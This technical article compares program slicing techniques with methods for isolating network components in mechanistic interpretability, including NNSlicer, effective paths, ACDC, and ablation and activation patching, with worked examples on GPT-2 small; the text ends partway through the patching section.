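# Methods for isolating the parts of a neural network's computation that shape its outputs

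## Program slices, computational graphs and the problem of isolation

A neural network takes numbers that encode an input and computes a prediction through a long series of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. Training sets the coefficients, called weights. In a language model, the prediction is a score for every word that might come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a trained network carries out. Much of their work is isolation, which means finding the operations that shape a given output and setting the rest aside.

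Software engineers have faced a version of this problem for decades. When a variable in a large program has the wrong value, the programmer wants to see only the code that could have produced that value. Program slicing provides an exact rule for excluding the rest. The same rule excludes almost nothing when applied to a neural network, and most of the difficulty of isolating parts of the network's computation comes from this.

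### Slicing a program

Weiser (1981), in *Program Slicing*, described slicing as a method that experienced programmers already used, and gave an algorithm that approximates it. The journal article of the same title, Weiser (1984), has the formal definition. A slicing criterion pairs one statement in the program with the variables to observe there. A slice is any runnable program that can be made by deleting zero or more statements from the original and that behaves the same with respect to the criterion. This means that on every input for which the original halts, the slice also halts and gives the chosen variables the same values at the chosen statement, though other variables may differ.

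Here is a program that computes a sum and a product from the same two inputs.

```
1  read(a)
2  read(b)
3  sum := a + b
4  product := a * b
5  write(sum)
6  write(product)
```

Take the value of `sum` at line 5 as the criterion and work backwards. Line 3 sets `sum`, using `a` and `b`, and lines 1 and 2 set those. Line 4 changes only `product`, which nothing on the way to line 5 uses, and line 6 comes too late to matter. Delete lines 4 and 6, and the remaining four lines print the same sum as before for every pair of numbers anyone could type in. (Weiser's own procedure would drop line 5 as well, since printing a variable doesn't change it.)

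Branches add a second kind of dependence. If line 3 were inside an `if a > 0`, the test would have to stay in the slice too, because it determines whether line 3 runs. *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) describes a way to handle both kinds with a graph that has a node for every statement and every test, and an edge wherever one depends on another. The slice is every node from which a path leads to the criterion. The exclusion rule, the condition for leaving a part out, is that no such path exists.

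The whole program always counts as a slice of itself, but Weiser proved that no algorithm can find the shortest slice in every case, because it would have to know whether an arbitrary piece of code ever finishes running. Tracing dependences gives a conservative slice, which may include unnecessary statements but never omits necessary ones. The number of unnecessary statements can be large in practice. Weiser sliced 19 student-written compilers, each 500 to 900 statements long, on their output statements, and the slices overlapped heavily because the parts of a compiler depend so closely on one another.

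A slice can be smaller if it has to hold for fewer inputs. Weiser's slices are static, meaning that they hold for all inputs. Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, pointed out that someone who is debugging usually has a single bad run to explain, and defined a dynamic slice, which has to preserve the chosen values only for one given input. The criterion therefore includes that input as a third element. Their example is a sorting program of fifteen numbered lines, run on the list (2, 4). The slice for the second element of the sorted list keeps only the line that reads the list and the line that prints it, because the list was already in order and the program never changed the 4. A static analysis that treats the whole list as one variable would have kept the sorting code.

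The two-line program gives the right answer for (2, 4), but it doesn't sort, so its answer for (4, 2) isn't guaranteed to be right. Shahandashti, Mohajer and colleagues (2024) still describe much the same tradeoff in *Program Slicing in the Era of Large Language Models*: static slices take less computation but are often larger than needed, while dynamic slices are more precise but require running the program.

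### A transformer as a graph

A network has no statements to delete, but it can still be compared to a program. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022, Olah likens interpreting a network to reverse engineering a compiled program, which is machine code without the programmer's variable names. In this comparison, the weights correspond to the program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, to the contents of memory.

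Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model widely used in this field, each vector has 768 numbers. Two kinds of component update these vectors in each layer. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks process each token's vector separately. Each neuron in an MLP block computes a single number from the token's vector, then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block.

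None of these components overwrites anything. Each takes the current vector as input and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, are the usual source for this way of looking at transformers, and the running total goes by the name of the residual stream. In the notation of Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the vector that reaches a given layer at position $i$ is

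$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

where $\mathrm{emb}(t_i)$ encodes the token, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ encodes its place in the text, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is whatever component $c$ added there, summed over all components before that layer. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. There is a small complication. The network rescales the vector at each layer, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, leaves that step out of the additive picture as an approximation.

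The network can be drawn as a computational graph. The nodes are heads and MLP blocks, or single neurons for more detail, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the first one's output can enter the second one's input. Since every output stays in the running total, a head in the first layer has an edge to every component in the ninth layer as well as the second. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Wang, who also includes individual neurons, counts 630 million candidate pairs. Conmy and colleagues note that these edges are partly a matter of description, because the software that runs the model keeps only the total and never computes the long-range connections separately.

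*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides a standard test case for isolation. GPT-2 small receives the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, and a person can state a procedure for it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name an average of 3.56 logits above the other, a gap that makes it about 35 times as probable, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The problem is to identify which of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks produce "Mary".

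### Why dependence keeps almost everything

The slicing rule drops whatever has no path to the chosen output. In *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) draw a toy network with two inputs, hidden layers of three and two neurons, and two outputs, for a total of nine neurons and 16 connections. Slicing this network on one output removes only the other output neuron and the two connections that lead into it.

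Slicing does little better on the sentence about Mary and John. The sentence has 14 tokens, so the 144 heads add to the residual stream in 2,016 places. Only 156 of these additions have no path to the final prediction. They come from the last layer's 12 heads at the 13 earlier tokens, and they affect only the predictions at those tokens. The slice keeps the other 1,860, or 92%, which include outputs from every head. Fixing the input cut the sorting program from fifteen lines to two because a program skips the branches it doesn't need. Fixing the input doesn't help here because a transformer runs all its heads and neurons on every text, and each head gives some weight, however small, to every token up to the current one.

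So the question has to be how much a part affects the output, rather than whether it does. Zhang and colleagues define a slice of a network as the set of neurons and connections that may "significantly" affect the chosen values. Their tool, NNSlicer, scores each contribution and keeps the larger ones.

Some of this measuring is possible without running the model at all. Wang's communication map takes the matrix $W$ with which one component writes to the residual stream and the matrix $R$ with which a later one reads from it, and computes

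$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}$$

which lies between 0 and 1. (The bars stand for the overall size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Only a value of exactly 0 would mean no dependence in Weiser's sense. Two components with randomly oriented matrices would have an average $C^2$ of 1/768 in GPT-2 small, and Wang finds that 70 to 89% of head pairs lie far from chance, some of them well above it and others well below. That is real structure, and it holds for all inputs, much like a static slice. But it describes the channels that the weights permit. Which of them carry anything when the text is about Mary and John is another matter, and for that one has to run the model.

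Conmy and colleagues do run it, and remove an edge whenever removal changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold. In one of their tests, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a plausible later year, and the procedure kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. This is a drastic reduction next to 92%, but while line 4 of the sum program is logically irrelevant to the sum, the discarded edges all still carry numbers toward the output. They were removed because their effect was small on the sentences chosen for the test, as judged by the chosen threshold. A slicer that traces dependences can err only by keeping too much, whereas a threshold can also remove an edge that mattered, or many edges with small effects that mattered together.

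### Four choices

Before measuring how much each part of a network contributes to its output, researchers must choose which inputs to use, how to measure the output, what counts as a part, and what to substitute for a part they remove. The workflow that Conmy and colleagues distilled from earlier studies includes all four choices, and they can change what the isolated part contains.

The inputs play the same role as in dynamic slicing, except that researchers rarely use only one. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their findings apply to sentences of that kind. They might not hold for a sentence with three names, and the method gives no reason to expect that they would.

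Which parts of a model seem relevant depends on how its output is measured. Wang and colleagues mostly track the gap between the two names' logits. A head that raises all names' logits equally doesn't change that gap, so it looks irrelevant even if the model would produce no name without it. The measure also affects how good the model seems at the task. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name outranks every other word, though the sentences may also differ.

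Units are probably the hardest of the four. A program is already divided into statements and variables. A network has heads, blocks and neurons, but Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that these aren't its natural divisions, since single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things. Olah compares the problem to reverse engineering machine code, where someone must first work out which stretches of memory belong together as one variable. He thinks the equivalent step for networks is arguably the central task of the field.

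Whether a model uses the same parts each time it does a task apparently depends a good deal on what counts as a part. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined five language models of two to four billion parameters, which have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, or between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. For each example of a task, they selected the highest-scoring tenth of the units, then checked how many of these were also selected for at least half of the other examples. The median share was 88.6% when the units were heads and blocks and 3.9% when they were neurons, under the same scoring method.

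The fourth choice, what to substitute for a removed part, has no real counterpart in slicing. Deleting line 4 leaves a shorter program that still runs. Removing a head's output from a running total puts a zero in its place, which is still a value, and possibly one that later components never received in training. Researchers therefore often substitute the head's average output or its output on a different sentence. Ablation is the general term for replacing a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input.

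### Sufficient and necessary

Once those choices are made, we can test an isolated part for sufficiency and necessity. A part is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with everything else ablated, and necessary if ablating it alone degrades the behaviour. In the sum program, lines 1, 2, 3 and 5 are together sufficient for printing the sum, and each is necessary.

Neither sufficiency nor necessity is worth much alone. Weiser's definition requires only sufficiency, so the whole program satisfies it, and a researcher can always make a piece of a network more sufficient by keeping more of it. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on the Mary and John task after they knocked out any one MLP block other than the first. The first block is therefore necessary, but it may be necessary for nearly every task, so this reveals little about how the model picks between two names.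 They also found that knocking out all the later blocks together made the task impossible, so testing them only one at a time would have wrongly suggested that the model needed none of them.

In a network, both properties also come in degrees. The isolated part reproduces the full model's behaviour more or less closely (researchers call this its faithfulness), and removing it does more or less damage. Removing any tenth of a model will do some damage. To account for this, Li and Subramani also ablate a random set of the same size, with the same mix of heads and blocks, drawn from outside the isolated part. They measure necessity as how much more accuracy is lost by ablating the isolated part than by ablating the random set.

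## Program slicing applied to neural networks

Zhang and colleagues built NNSlicer for image classifiers, networks that compute a score for each of several classes, such as cat or truck, from an image's pixels. They present it as the first systematic attempt at dynamic slicing of neural networks. The slicing criterion is a pair $C = (I, O)$, where $I$ is a set of inputs and $O$ is a set of output neurons. To investigate why a network classified a photograph as a truck, a researcher would put that photograph in $I$ and the "truck" neuron in $O$.

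### How NNSlicer scores a contribution

A neuron's activation is hard to interpret alone. A value of 9 might be a strong response to one picture or roughly what the neuron computes for every picture. NNSlicer therefore first runs the whole training set through the network and records each neuron's mean activation. This profiling pass is done once and can be reused for any number of slices. NNSlicer then runs a forward pass on the inputs in $I$ and records $\Delta y$, the difference between each neuron's activation and its mean.

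A large difference doesn't make a neuron important for the criterion, since a neuron that responds strongly to cats may have no effect on the truck score. So a third pass works backwards from the neurons in $O$. When a neuron $n$ computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the local contribution of input $i$ is

$$contrib_i = CONTRIB_n \times \Delta y \times w_i\,\Delta x_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on the connection, $\Delta x_i$ is the input's difference from its mean, and $CONTRIB_n$ is the total that neuron $n$ has already received from later layers. NNSlicer adds only the sign of the resulting contribution, +1 or −1, to the totals of the input neuron and its connection, because contributions from different kinds of operation have different scales. It then repeats this step for every neuron with a non-zero total until it reaches the input image.

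Small contributions get dropped on the way. NNSlicer sorts a neuron's inputs from the smallest contribution to the largest and excludes as many as it can from the small end, as long as

$$\left|\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{j} w_i\,\Delta x_i}{y}\right| < \theta$$

where $y$ is the neuron's activation and $1$ to $j$ are the excluded inputs. (The published formula sums over all the inputs, which looks like a misprint.)

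In this example, a neuron has three inputs, a mean activation of 9 and an activation of 12 on this image, so $\Delta y = 3$. We take $CONTRIB_n$ to be 1.

| Input | Weight | Mean | Value on this image | Weight × value | Weight × difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| $x_2$ | −1 | 1 | 3 | −3 | −2 | −6 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Excluding $x_3$ gives 1/12, or 0.083. Excluding both $x_2$ and $x_3$ gives |1 − 2|/12, also 0.083, and excluding all three inputs gives 0.25. With $\theta = 0.1$, NNSlicer therefore drops $x_2$ and $x_3$ and keeps $x_1$ with a score of +1. Excluding $x_2$ alone would give 0.167, well over the threshold. NNSlicer drops it only because its effect partly cancels that of $x_3$ on this image. With $\theta = 0.05$, all three inputs would stay, and $x_2$ would score −1 because it lowers the neuron's activation.

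The threshold measures the effect of returning the dropped inputs to their means, which in this example would put the neuron at 13 instead of 12. But deleting the two connections removes the means too, which leaves the neuron at 6.

Keeping only signs can also exclude a neuron that has a strong effect. Suppose a neuron strongly supports one neuron in the next layer and very slightly opposes another. Its contributions of +1 and −1 sum to 0, so the slice excludes it, along with anything that reaches the output only through it. The same cancellation can happen across images, because NNSlicer adds up the totals for all the inputs in $I$.

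### What the tests measured

Zhang and colleagues first used the slices to detect adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that the network misclassifies them. They worked with ResNet10, a small classifier with about 300,000 weights, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. They trained a decision tree on the slices of 10,000 ordinary images to predict each image's class. The detector flags a new image if the tree and the network predict different classes for it.

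They then tried 17 attacks on 500 randomly chosen images each, and gave the detector every altered image that fooled the network, together with its original. The detector caught all the altered images (a recall of 1.0). Its precision, the share of flagged images that really were adversarial, averaged 0.83.

The test used one original for every altered image, so a precision of 0.83 means that the detector also flagged about a fifth of the originals. Adversarial images are presumably rare in normal use, so most of the alarms there would be false. The detector also needs only slices that differ between classes, and slices can differ without containing enough of the network to classify anything.

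The pruning test comes closer to checking sufficiency. For various subsets of the ten classes, Zhang and colleagues ranked the connections in each layer by their total contribution to those classes and deleted the lowest. With 55% of the weights deleted and no retraining, average accuracy on the chosen classes was around 80% (above 80%, according to the paper's introduction). Deleting the smallest weights instead, or ranking by contribution to all ten classes, kept accuracy high only while less than 45% of the weights were deleted. Accuracy on the classes outside the subset fell much further, as it should if the slice is specific to its criterion. Still, a slice with 45% of the weights is large, and the experimenters set its size directly instead of using $\theta$ to determine it.

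A third test resembles a check of whether the selected weights are necessary. It hid the half of the weights that NNSlicer ranked highest for certain classes, then let a simulated thief retrain the network for five passes through up to 50,000 images. Accuracy on those classes stayed below 10%, compared with above 30% when a random half was hidden, so the selected weights mattered more than a random set of the same size.

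Slicing with NNSlicer is slow. A single image took about 39 seconds on ResNet10 and 553 seconds on ResNet18, which has 11 million weights. The backward pass took nearly all of that time. Processing images in batches cut the ResNet18 time to about 45 seconds per image. NNSlicer has rules for five operations common in image classifiers, and a transformer would need new ones, starting with a rule for attention.

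### Effective paths and local thresholds

NNSlicer's main competitor in these tests was the effective path, which Qiu, Leng and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019). They took the idea from path profiling, which compilers use to find the instruction sequences a program executes most often. Their method starts at the predicted class's neuron. It ranks that neuron's inputs by weight times value and keeps the smallest set that supplies at least a share $\theta$ of the neuron's value, usually half. It then repeats this for each neuron it kept.

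In the example above, half of 12 is 6, and $x_3$ supplies 9 by itself, so the effective path keeps only $x_3$. NNSlicer with $\theta = 0.1$ keeps only $x_1$. Both choices make sense, because the effective path measures contributions to the neuron's value, while NNSlicer measures contributions to its change from the usual value. Most of the 12 comes from $x_3$, which is high on every image, but the rise from the usual 9 comes mainly from $x_1$. Zhang and colleagues object that effective paths include neurons with large values for any input and miss negative contributions. The second objection holds at any threshold, since the method never keeps $x_2$, which would only lower the sum.

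When Zhang and colleagues trained their decision tree on effective paths, it also caught every adversarial image, but with a precision of 0.67. The detector that Qiu and colleagues designed instead measures how much of an image's path lies inside the combined path of its predicted class, and they fitted it partly on adversarial examples, so the decision tree's result isn't quite a test of it. Their detector's score for separating adversarial from normal images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 to 0.95 on LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. On ResNet-50, a much larger classifier, it was mostly 0.88 to 0.89.

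The paths are somewhat specialised. In LeNet, the paths for two different digits shared, on average, about half of their combined connections. The path for the digit 1 was the most distinctive, with an overlap of around 0.35, and the paths for 5 and 8 were the most alike, at 0.6.

Both methods apply $\theta$ to one neuron at a time, which guarantees little about the final output. Even in the easiest case, where all weights and activations are positive, the guarantee shrinks with each layer. At $\theta = 0.5$, a second-layer neuron keeps inputs that normally supply at least half its value, but those inputs may be at half strength, so only a quarter of its value is guaranteed. After $L$ layers the guaranteed share is $\theta^L$, or about 0.001 for ten layers. Real networks usually lose much less than this, but negative weights remove even this guarantee. If a neuron computes 100 minus 99, a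 1% error in the first number can double the result or reduce it to zero. A classifier's answer also depends on which score is highest, and a path traced back from the "truck" output neuron leaves out whatever kept the "cat" score lower.

Zhang and colleagues define a slice in terms of contributions to the output, but their algorithm compares each contribution only with the next neuron. Testing whether the slice works as a whole requires running it, as they did when pruning.

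### The comparison in other work

Zhang and colleagues draw the comparison with slicing most explicitly and suggest other kinds. Static slicing might be faster because it wouldn't process each input. Conditioned slicing, which covers all inputs that meet a condition, might reveal the lighting or viewpoint under which a classifier is vulnerable. Amorphous slicing could merge neurons as well as delete them. They also ask whether different slices could be combined into a new model.

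Software engineers have also looked for ways to reuse only part of a trained network. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) describes removing the weights that are irrelevant to a new task, such as recognising birds. Someone who adapts a public network normally keeps most of its weights, so adversarial examples that fool the original are likely to fool the adapted version too. Removing the irrelevant weights is partly meant to improve security, because it also removes the defects that come with them.

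Several other slicing variants, developed for ordinary software, help clarify what it means to exclude part of a network. The parallels with networks drawn below are an interpretation.

### Delete, run and compare

*ORBS* (Binkley, Gold and colleagues, 2014) slices programs by observing their behavior instead of tracing dependences. The tool deletes up to three consecutive lines, rebuilds the program, runs it on the chosen inputs and keeps the deletion if the chosen variable takes exactly the same values as before. It works from the last line to the first, and repeats the pass until it can delete nothing more. On two source files of the command shell bash, it removed 9,417 of 10,804 lines, which took 42,793 compilations and almost six hours.

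The result is correct by construction for the inputs tried, but may not be correct for others. Binkley, Gold and colleagues (2015) note in *ORBS and the limits of static slicing* that dynamic analysis can compute only an under-approximation of the true slice.

An older method, critical slicing, tests whether each line is needed by deleting it alone from the otherwise complete program, then removes all the dispensable lines together. The resulting program can be badly wrong, as a lightly adapted example from *ORBS* shows.

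```
1  a := 0
2  b := 0
3  a := 1
4  b := 1
5  x := 5 / (a + b)
6  if x > 0 then y := 1 else y := 2
```

Deleting either line 3 or line 4 alone leaves `y` at 1, so critical slicing drops both, and the program then divides by zero. When Binkley and colleagues implemented critical slicing and tried it on 37 criteria, only 11 of the slices were valid. Their own slicer works backwards through the program, so it deletes line 4 first and then keeps line 3, which has become necessary. If it worked forwards, it would keep line 4 instead.

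Critical slicing of a neural network means ablating its components one at a time and discarding those that seem not to matter. It fails in the same way as critical slicing of a program. GPT-2 small could still handle the Mary and John sentences with any one later MLP block removed, but not with all of them removed. Observation-based slicing corresponds to removing parts cumulatively, with a new run after each removal. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues used to reduce GPT-2 small to 68 edges, is a method of this kind.

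Program slicing carries over imperfectly to neural networks because programs can pass a test of exact equality. If each of a thousand successive deletions leaves a value identical, the value is still identical at the end. Removing part of a network almost always shifts the output slightly, so researchers have to accept small shifts, and these add up. If each removal may move the output by 0.01 from where the last one left it, a hundred removals may move it by 1. Comparing each candidate with the original output limits the total shift, but the parts that happen to be tested first can then use up the allowance. A network with a part missing also still returns an answer, good or bad, with no equivalent of a compiler error or a division by zero to show that something broke.

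Even in software, the effect of deleting something depends on what remains in its place. *Assessing the Impact of Execution Environment on Observation-Based Slicing* (Binkley and Moonen, 2022) describes a function that sets a variable to 42 and returns it. The line that sets the variable looks removable if an earlier function happened to leave 42 in the same memory location. Binkley and Moonen sliced 69 C programs under seven setups, built from three ways of compiling and running the code. After they filtered out unstable and inadequately tested cases, about one comparison in three gave different slices. They propose accepting a deletion only if it passes in several environments, which tends to produce larger slices.

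The replacement value used in an ablation can mislead in the same way as leftover memory, because a part seems unnecessary whenever the replacement is close to what the part would have computed. A similar precaution would be to try several replacements and exclude a part only if all of them leave the behaviour intact. Binkley and Moonen can also check their result against a dependence-based slicer, which correctly keeps the line that sets the variable to 42, but no replacement value provides such a standard for a network.

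### Thin slices

A full slice can be correct but too long to read. *Thin Slicing* (Sridharan, Fink and Bodík, 2007) keeps only producer statements, which help compute a value or copy it to the point of interest. It omits statements that only explain why a copy took place, such as the test on a branch or the code that located the right object in memory. In one example, a program reads full names, stores the first names in a list and later prints them, but it prints "Joh" for "John Doe". The traditional slice contains all the code shown, while the thin slice has six statements. Following those statements back from the print statement leads to the line that cuts the name one letter short.

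In simulated tasks, programmers working from thin slices had to inspect fewer statements to find the relevant ones than with traditional slices: 3.3 times fewer when debugging and 9.4 times fewer when trying to understand a program. A thin slice generally doesn't run, because it leaves out code such as the statements that create the list. A programmer can add the omitted explanations back with further thin slices, until the result is the traditional slice.

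Attention can be divided in a similar way. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and, separately, what information to copy from it. Treating the weights as fixed and tracing only the copied information gives something like a thin slice. This makes the trace much simpler, but it can leave out the most interesting part. In the sentence about Mary and John, the task is to choose between the names, but the trace might lead from the answer back to the token "Mary" without including anything that made a head attend to "Mary" instead of "John".

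Sridharan and colleagues could leave out control statements because the ones that mattered were nearly always close by in the source code, where a programmer would notice them. In a neural network, the components that direct an attention head can be several layers before it, and nothing marks them as relevant.

### Code that didn't run

Thin slicing deliberately leaves out control dependences, but a dynamic slice can also lose them by accident, as in this program from *Unions of Slices are not Slices* (De Lucia, Harman and colleagues, 2003).

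```
1  read(n)
2  x := 1
3  y := 2
4  if n = 1
5      y := 1
6  if y = 2
7      x := 2
```

When `n` is 1, `x` ends up as 1, and the dynamic slice for `x` contains only line 2. But `x` kept that value only because line 5 changed `y`, which prevented line 7 from running. A programmer who expected `x` to be 2 would learn nothing useful from this slice. Relevant slicing adds the tests that would have affected the chosen value if they had gone the other way, and the lines that determined the outcomes of those tests. Here it adds lines 1, 4, 5 and 6.

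A neuron may also affect the output by being inactive. Many networks use a rectifier, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Suppose a neuron averages 3 and normally lowers the truck score, but outputs 0 on a particular photograph. An effective path can leave this neuron out because zero adds nothing to any sum. NNSlicer can detect it because 0 is 3 below the mean, but its rule for rectifiers assigns no contribution to a negative input, so the trace stops there. The slice can therefore include the inactive neuron but omit everything that made it inactive. Attribution graphs have a related limitation because they contain only active features.

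The whole remedy is difficult to apply to a neural network. The program has two tests, each with only one alternative outcome, but a network has many inactive neurons that some change to the input could have activated. Adding back the causes of all this inactivity would bring back most of the network. A researcher has to choose an alternative first, such as a counterfactual input for which the answer would have been "cat", and then look for neurons that are inactive on the original input but active on the counterfactual one.

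### Unions of slices

Qiu and colleagues slice a network for each image separately, then take the union of the paths for all correctly classified training images of a class. The union for the entire training set contains from 13.8% of the connections in LeNet-5 to 41.7% in Inception-v4.

De Lucia and colleagues show that, for programs, such a union may not be a slice. In the program above, the slice for `n` equal to 1 is line 2, and the slice for `n` equal to 2 is lines 3, 6 and 7. When all four lines run together, `x` is always 2, which is wrong when `n` is 1. Line 5 prevents this in the full program, but neither slice needs it, so the union omits it.

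The same thing happens with a neuron that computes $x_1 + x_2 - x_3$. On image A the inputs are 5, 4 and 4, so the neuron's value is 5, and $x_1$ alone reproduces it. On image B the inputs are 0, 4 and 0, and $x_2$ alone reproduces the value of 4. The combined slice, $x_1 + x_2$, gives 9 on image A, which is worse than the result from $x_1$ alone, because it includes $x_2$ without the $x_3$ that cancels it.

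De Lucia and colleagues found that unions of static program slices can fail under Weiser's definition, which allows any deletion that preserves the chosen values. Unions are safe if the slicer traces dependences, because it then keeps every line on which a kept line depends. In a neural network, that rule would keep nearly everything. Dynamic slices can interfere with each other even when they preserve dependences, so De Lucia and colleagues point to Hall's simultaneous dynamic slicing, which builds one slice for all the inputs together. Danicic, De Lucia and Harman (2004) returned to the problem of unions in *Building executable union slices using conditioned slicing*.

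The corresponding check for a network is to run the combined part on every image with everything else removed. Qiu and colleagues instead deactivate portions of the path, and they report that accuracy drops as soon as they begin. This is evidence that the path contains connections the network needs, but the path could still misclassify images when run alone.

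## Ablation and activation patching

Deactivating part of a network, as Qiu and colleagues did with their paths, is a form of ablation. An ablation experiment compares two runs on the same text. The first is normal, and in the second the researcher overwrites one part's value:

$$\mathrm{effect}(A) = m(x) - m(x;\, A \leftarrow a)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $A$ is the part, $a$ is the replacement value and $m$ is the output measure, such as the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John". The effect is positive if the part raised the measure and negative if it lowered it. Researchers usually exclude any part whose effect is close to zero.

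The result can depend heavily on $a$. Suppose the score of the right answer is twice the output of one attention head. The head outputs 5 on this input, so the normal score is 10. It outputs 4 on average and 1 on a counterfactual input, an altered text with a different right answer.

| Replacement | Value | New score | Effect | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 10 | Everything the head adds |
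| Average | 4 | 8 | 2 | How much more it adds here than usual |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 8 | How much of the difference between the two inputs passes through it |

These numbers are all correct, but a researcher who excludes every part with an effect below 3 would exclude this head based on the second experiment and keep it based on the other two.

### What each replacement keeps and destroys

Zero ablation removes everything a part contributes, including any constant amount that it adds on every input and that later components may depend on. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activation of zero is not special. If a head's output is always between 3 and 6, setting it to 0 gives the later layers an input they were not trained to handle. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying networks that score other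 models' answers, calls zero ablation out-of-distribution "by construction" and suggests using it when no contrasting pair of inputs is available. The objection is weaker for a neuron behind a rectifier, because its output is often zero anyway.

Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across a chosen set of inputs and removes what varies. An average over sentences like the one about Mary and John preserves the information that the text is a sentence of that kind, while an average over general text mostly doesn't. The mean can also be a value that never occurs, such as 4 for a head that outputs 0 on half of the inputs and 8 on the other half.

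Resampling ablation replaces a part's value with the value it takes on another input, drawn at random. The part produces this value on some text, so the value is normal in itself, but it carries information about the wrong text. For example, if an attention head normally signals which name occurs twice, the later layers may now receive "Tom" from this head and "John" from other heads, a combination that may never arise in a normal run.

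Mean ablation and resampling can give quite different results for the same head. Suppose the head in the first example outputs 5 on this input, and 0 or 8 equally often on other inputs. Mean ablation lowers the score from 10 to 8, a change of 2. Resampling lowers the score to 0 or raises it to 16, so the size of the change is 10 or 6, with an average of 8.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which either makes the network treat the text as a different text or conflicts with the other components and produces an incoherent state. Only deletion shows how much the network relied on the part. To reduce spoofing, they replace the part with the constant that keeps the network's output as close as possible to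 normal:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x;\, A \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the network's output on $x$, $L$ measures how much two outputs differ, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the inputs for the task. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. In the example above, if $L$ is the squared change in the score, the best constant is the mean, and the effect is again 2.

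No other replacement that is independent of the input does less damage on average than optimal ablation, which uses the best constant. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they can't do less damage. Resampling picks a constant at random each time, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant. Any additional damage from these other methods therefore comes from spoofing.

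This extra damage was large in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and MLP block. They also ranked these components by importance under each method and compared the rankings with the one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from the same sentence with random names.

| Ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
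|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, at least two-thirds of the damage measured by zero, mean or resampling ablation came from the replacement value, not from the lost information. Counterfactual ablation caused much less of this extra damage, probably because its replacement value comes from a sentence that differs only in its names, and so conflicts less with the other components. But it doesn't remove all the information, because the replacement value still contains some about the original sentence.

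Optimal ablation can also miss a component that the answer depends on. A head that outputs 5 on every input for the task has an effect of 10 under zero ablation but no effect under mean, resampling or optimal ablation, because these three methods measure only what varies across the chosen inputs. The best constant may also be a value that the network never produces, since gradient descent chooses it only to minimize damage.

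Researchers haven't agreed on what should replace an ablated activation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that zero, mean and resampling ablation may lead to different circuits for the same model and task, although they cite earlier studies for this and didn't compare the replacements themselves. Scores for whole circuits also change with the replacement.

### Patching in two directions

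Activation patching takes the replacement from a second run that the researcher has chosen for comparison. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". It takes three runs:

1. Run the normal prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the counterfactual prompt and save the activations.
3. Run one of the prompts again, but overwrite one part's value with the value saved from the other prompt, and let everything after it recompute.

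The third run can patch values in either direction. Noising inserts a Louvre value into the Colosseum run to test whether the part's normal value is necessary, which it is if the score for "Rome" falls. Denoising inserts a Colosseum value into the Louvre run to test whether that value alone is sufficient to bring "Rome" back.

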